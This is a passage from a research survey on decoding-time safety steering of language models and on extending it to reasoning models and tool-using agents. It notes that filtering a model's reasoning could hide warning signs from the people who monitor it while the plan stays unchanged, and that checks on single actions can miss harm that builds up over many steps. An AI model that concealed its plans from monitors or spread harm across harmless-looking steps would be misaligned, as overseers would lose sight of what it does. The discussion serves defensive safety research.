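Token-level steering becomes harder as texts get longer. The bound holds at any length if the values are exact, but with an imperfect estimator, each additional token is another chance for the estimate to fall below the cutoff by mistake. The longest HH-RLHF answers in the test of the value estimator by answer length had about 2,000 characters. A cutoff calibrated on those would probably interfere far more often in a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, and developers would need to recalibrate it on texts of that length.

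The direct evidence on reasoning models comes from Kortukov and colleagues, whose method chooses among whole sentences instead of tokens. It is unclear how steering the reasoning affects its usefulness to people who monitor it. A filter that rejects dangerous-sounding sentences could remove the warning signs without changing the model's plan.

With agents, which use tools such as a command line or an email account, the harm may come from an action. The command to delete a folder is the same whether the folder holds temporary files or a company's only backup. The value function would have to predict what happens after the command runs, so it would need to average over the outside world's possible responses as well as the model's next tokens. Training it would require letting agents finish many tasks in a realistic simulation and judging the consequences.

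None of the tests of Controlled Decoding, ARGS, CARDS, value filtering or SafeDecoding described here gave the model tools, so there is no direct evidence that these methods make agents safer. The closest result is from *Proxy Policy Steering*, which uses the DExperts arithmetic to steer a robot's movements but measured task success, not safety.

For agents, checking each complete action before it runs looks more promising than steering its wording. A tool call has no effect until the software executes it, and no user is reading it as it is generated, so the software can discard a dangerous call and ask for another. This removes the main advantage of token-by-token steering over rejecting drafts. But checking single actions would still miss harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps. A running safety record like the one in InferenceGuard might help, if someone can define what to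 count.
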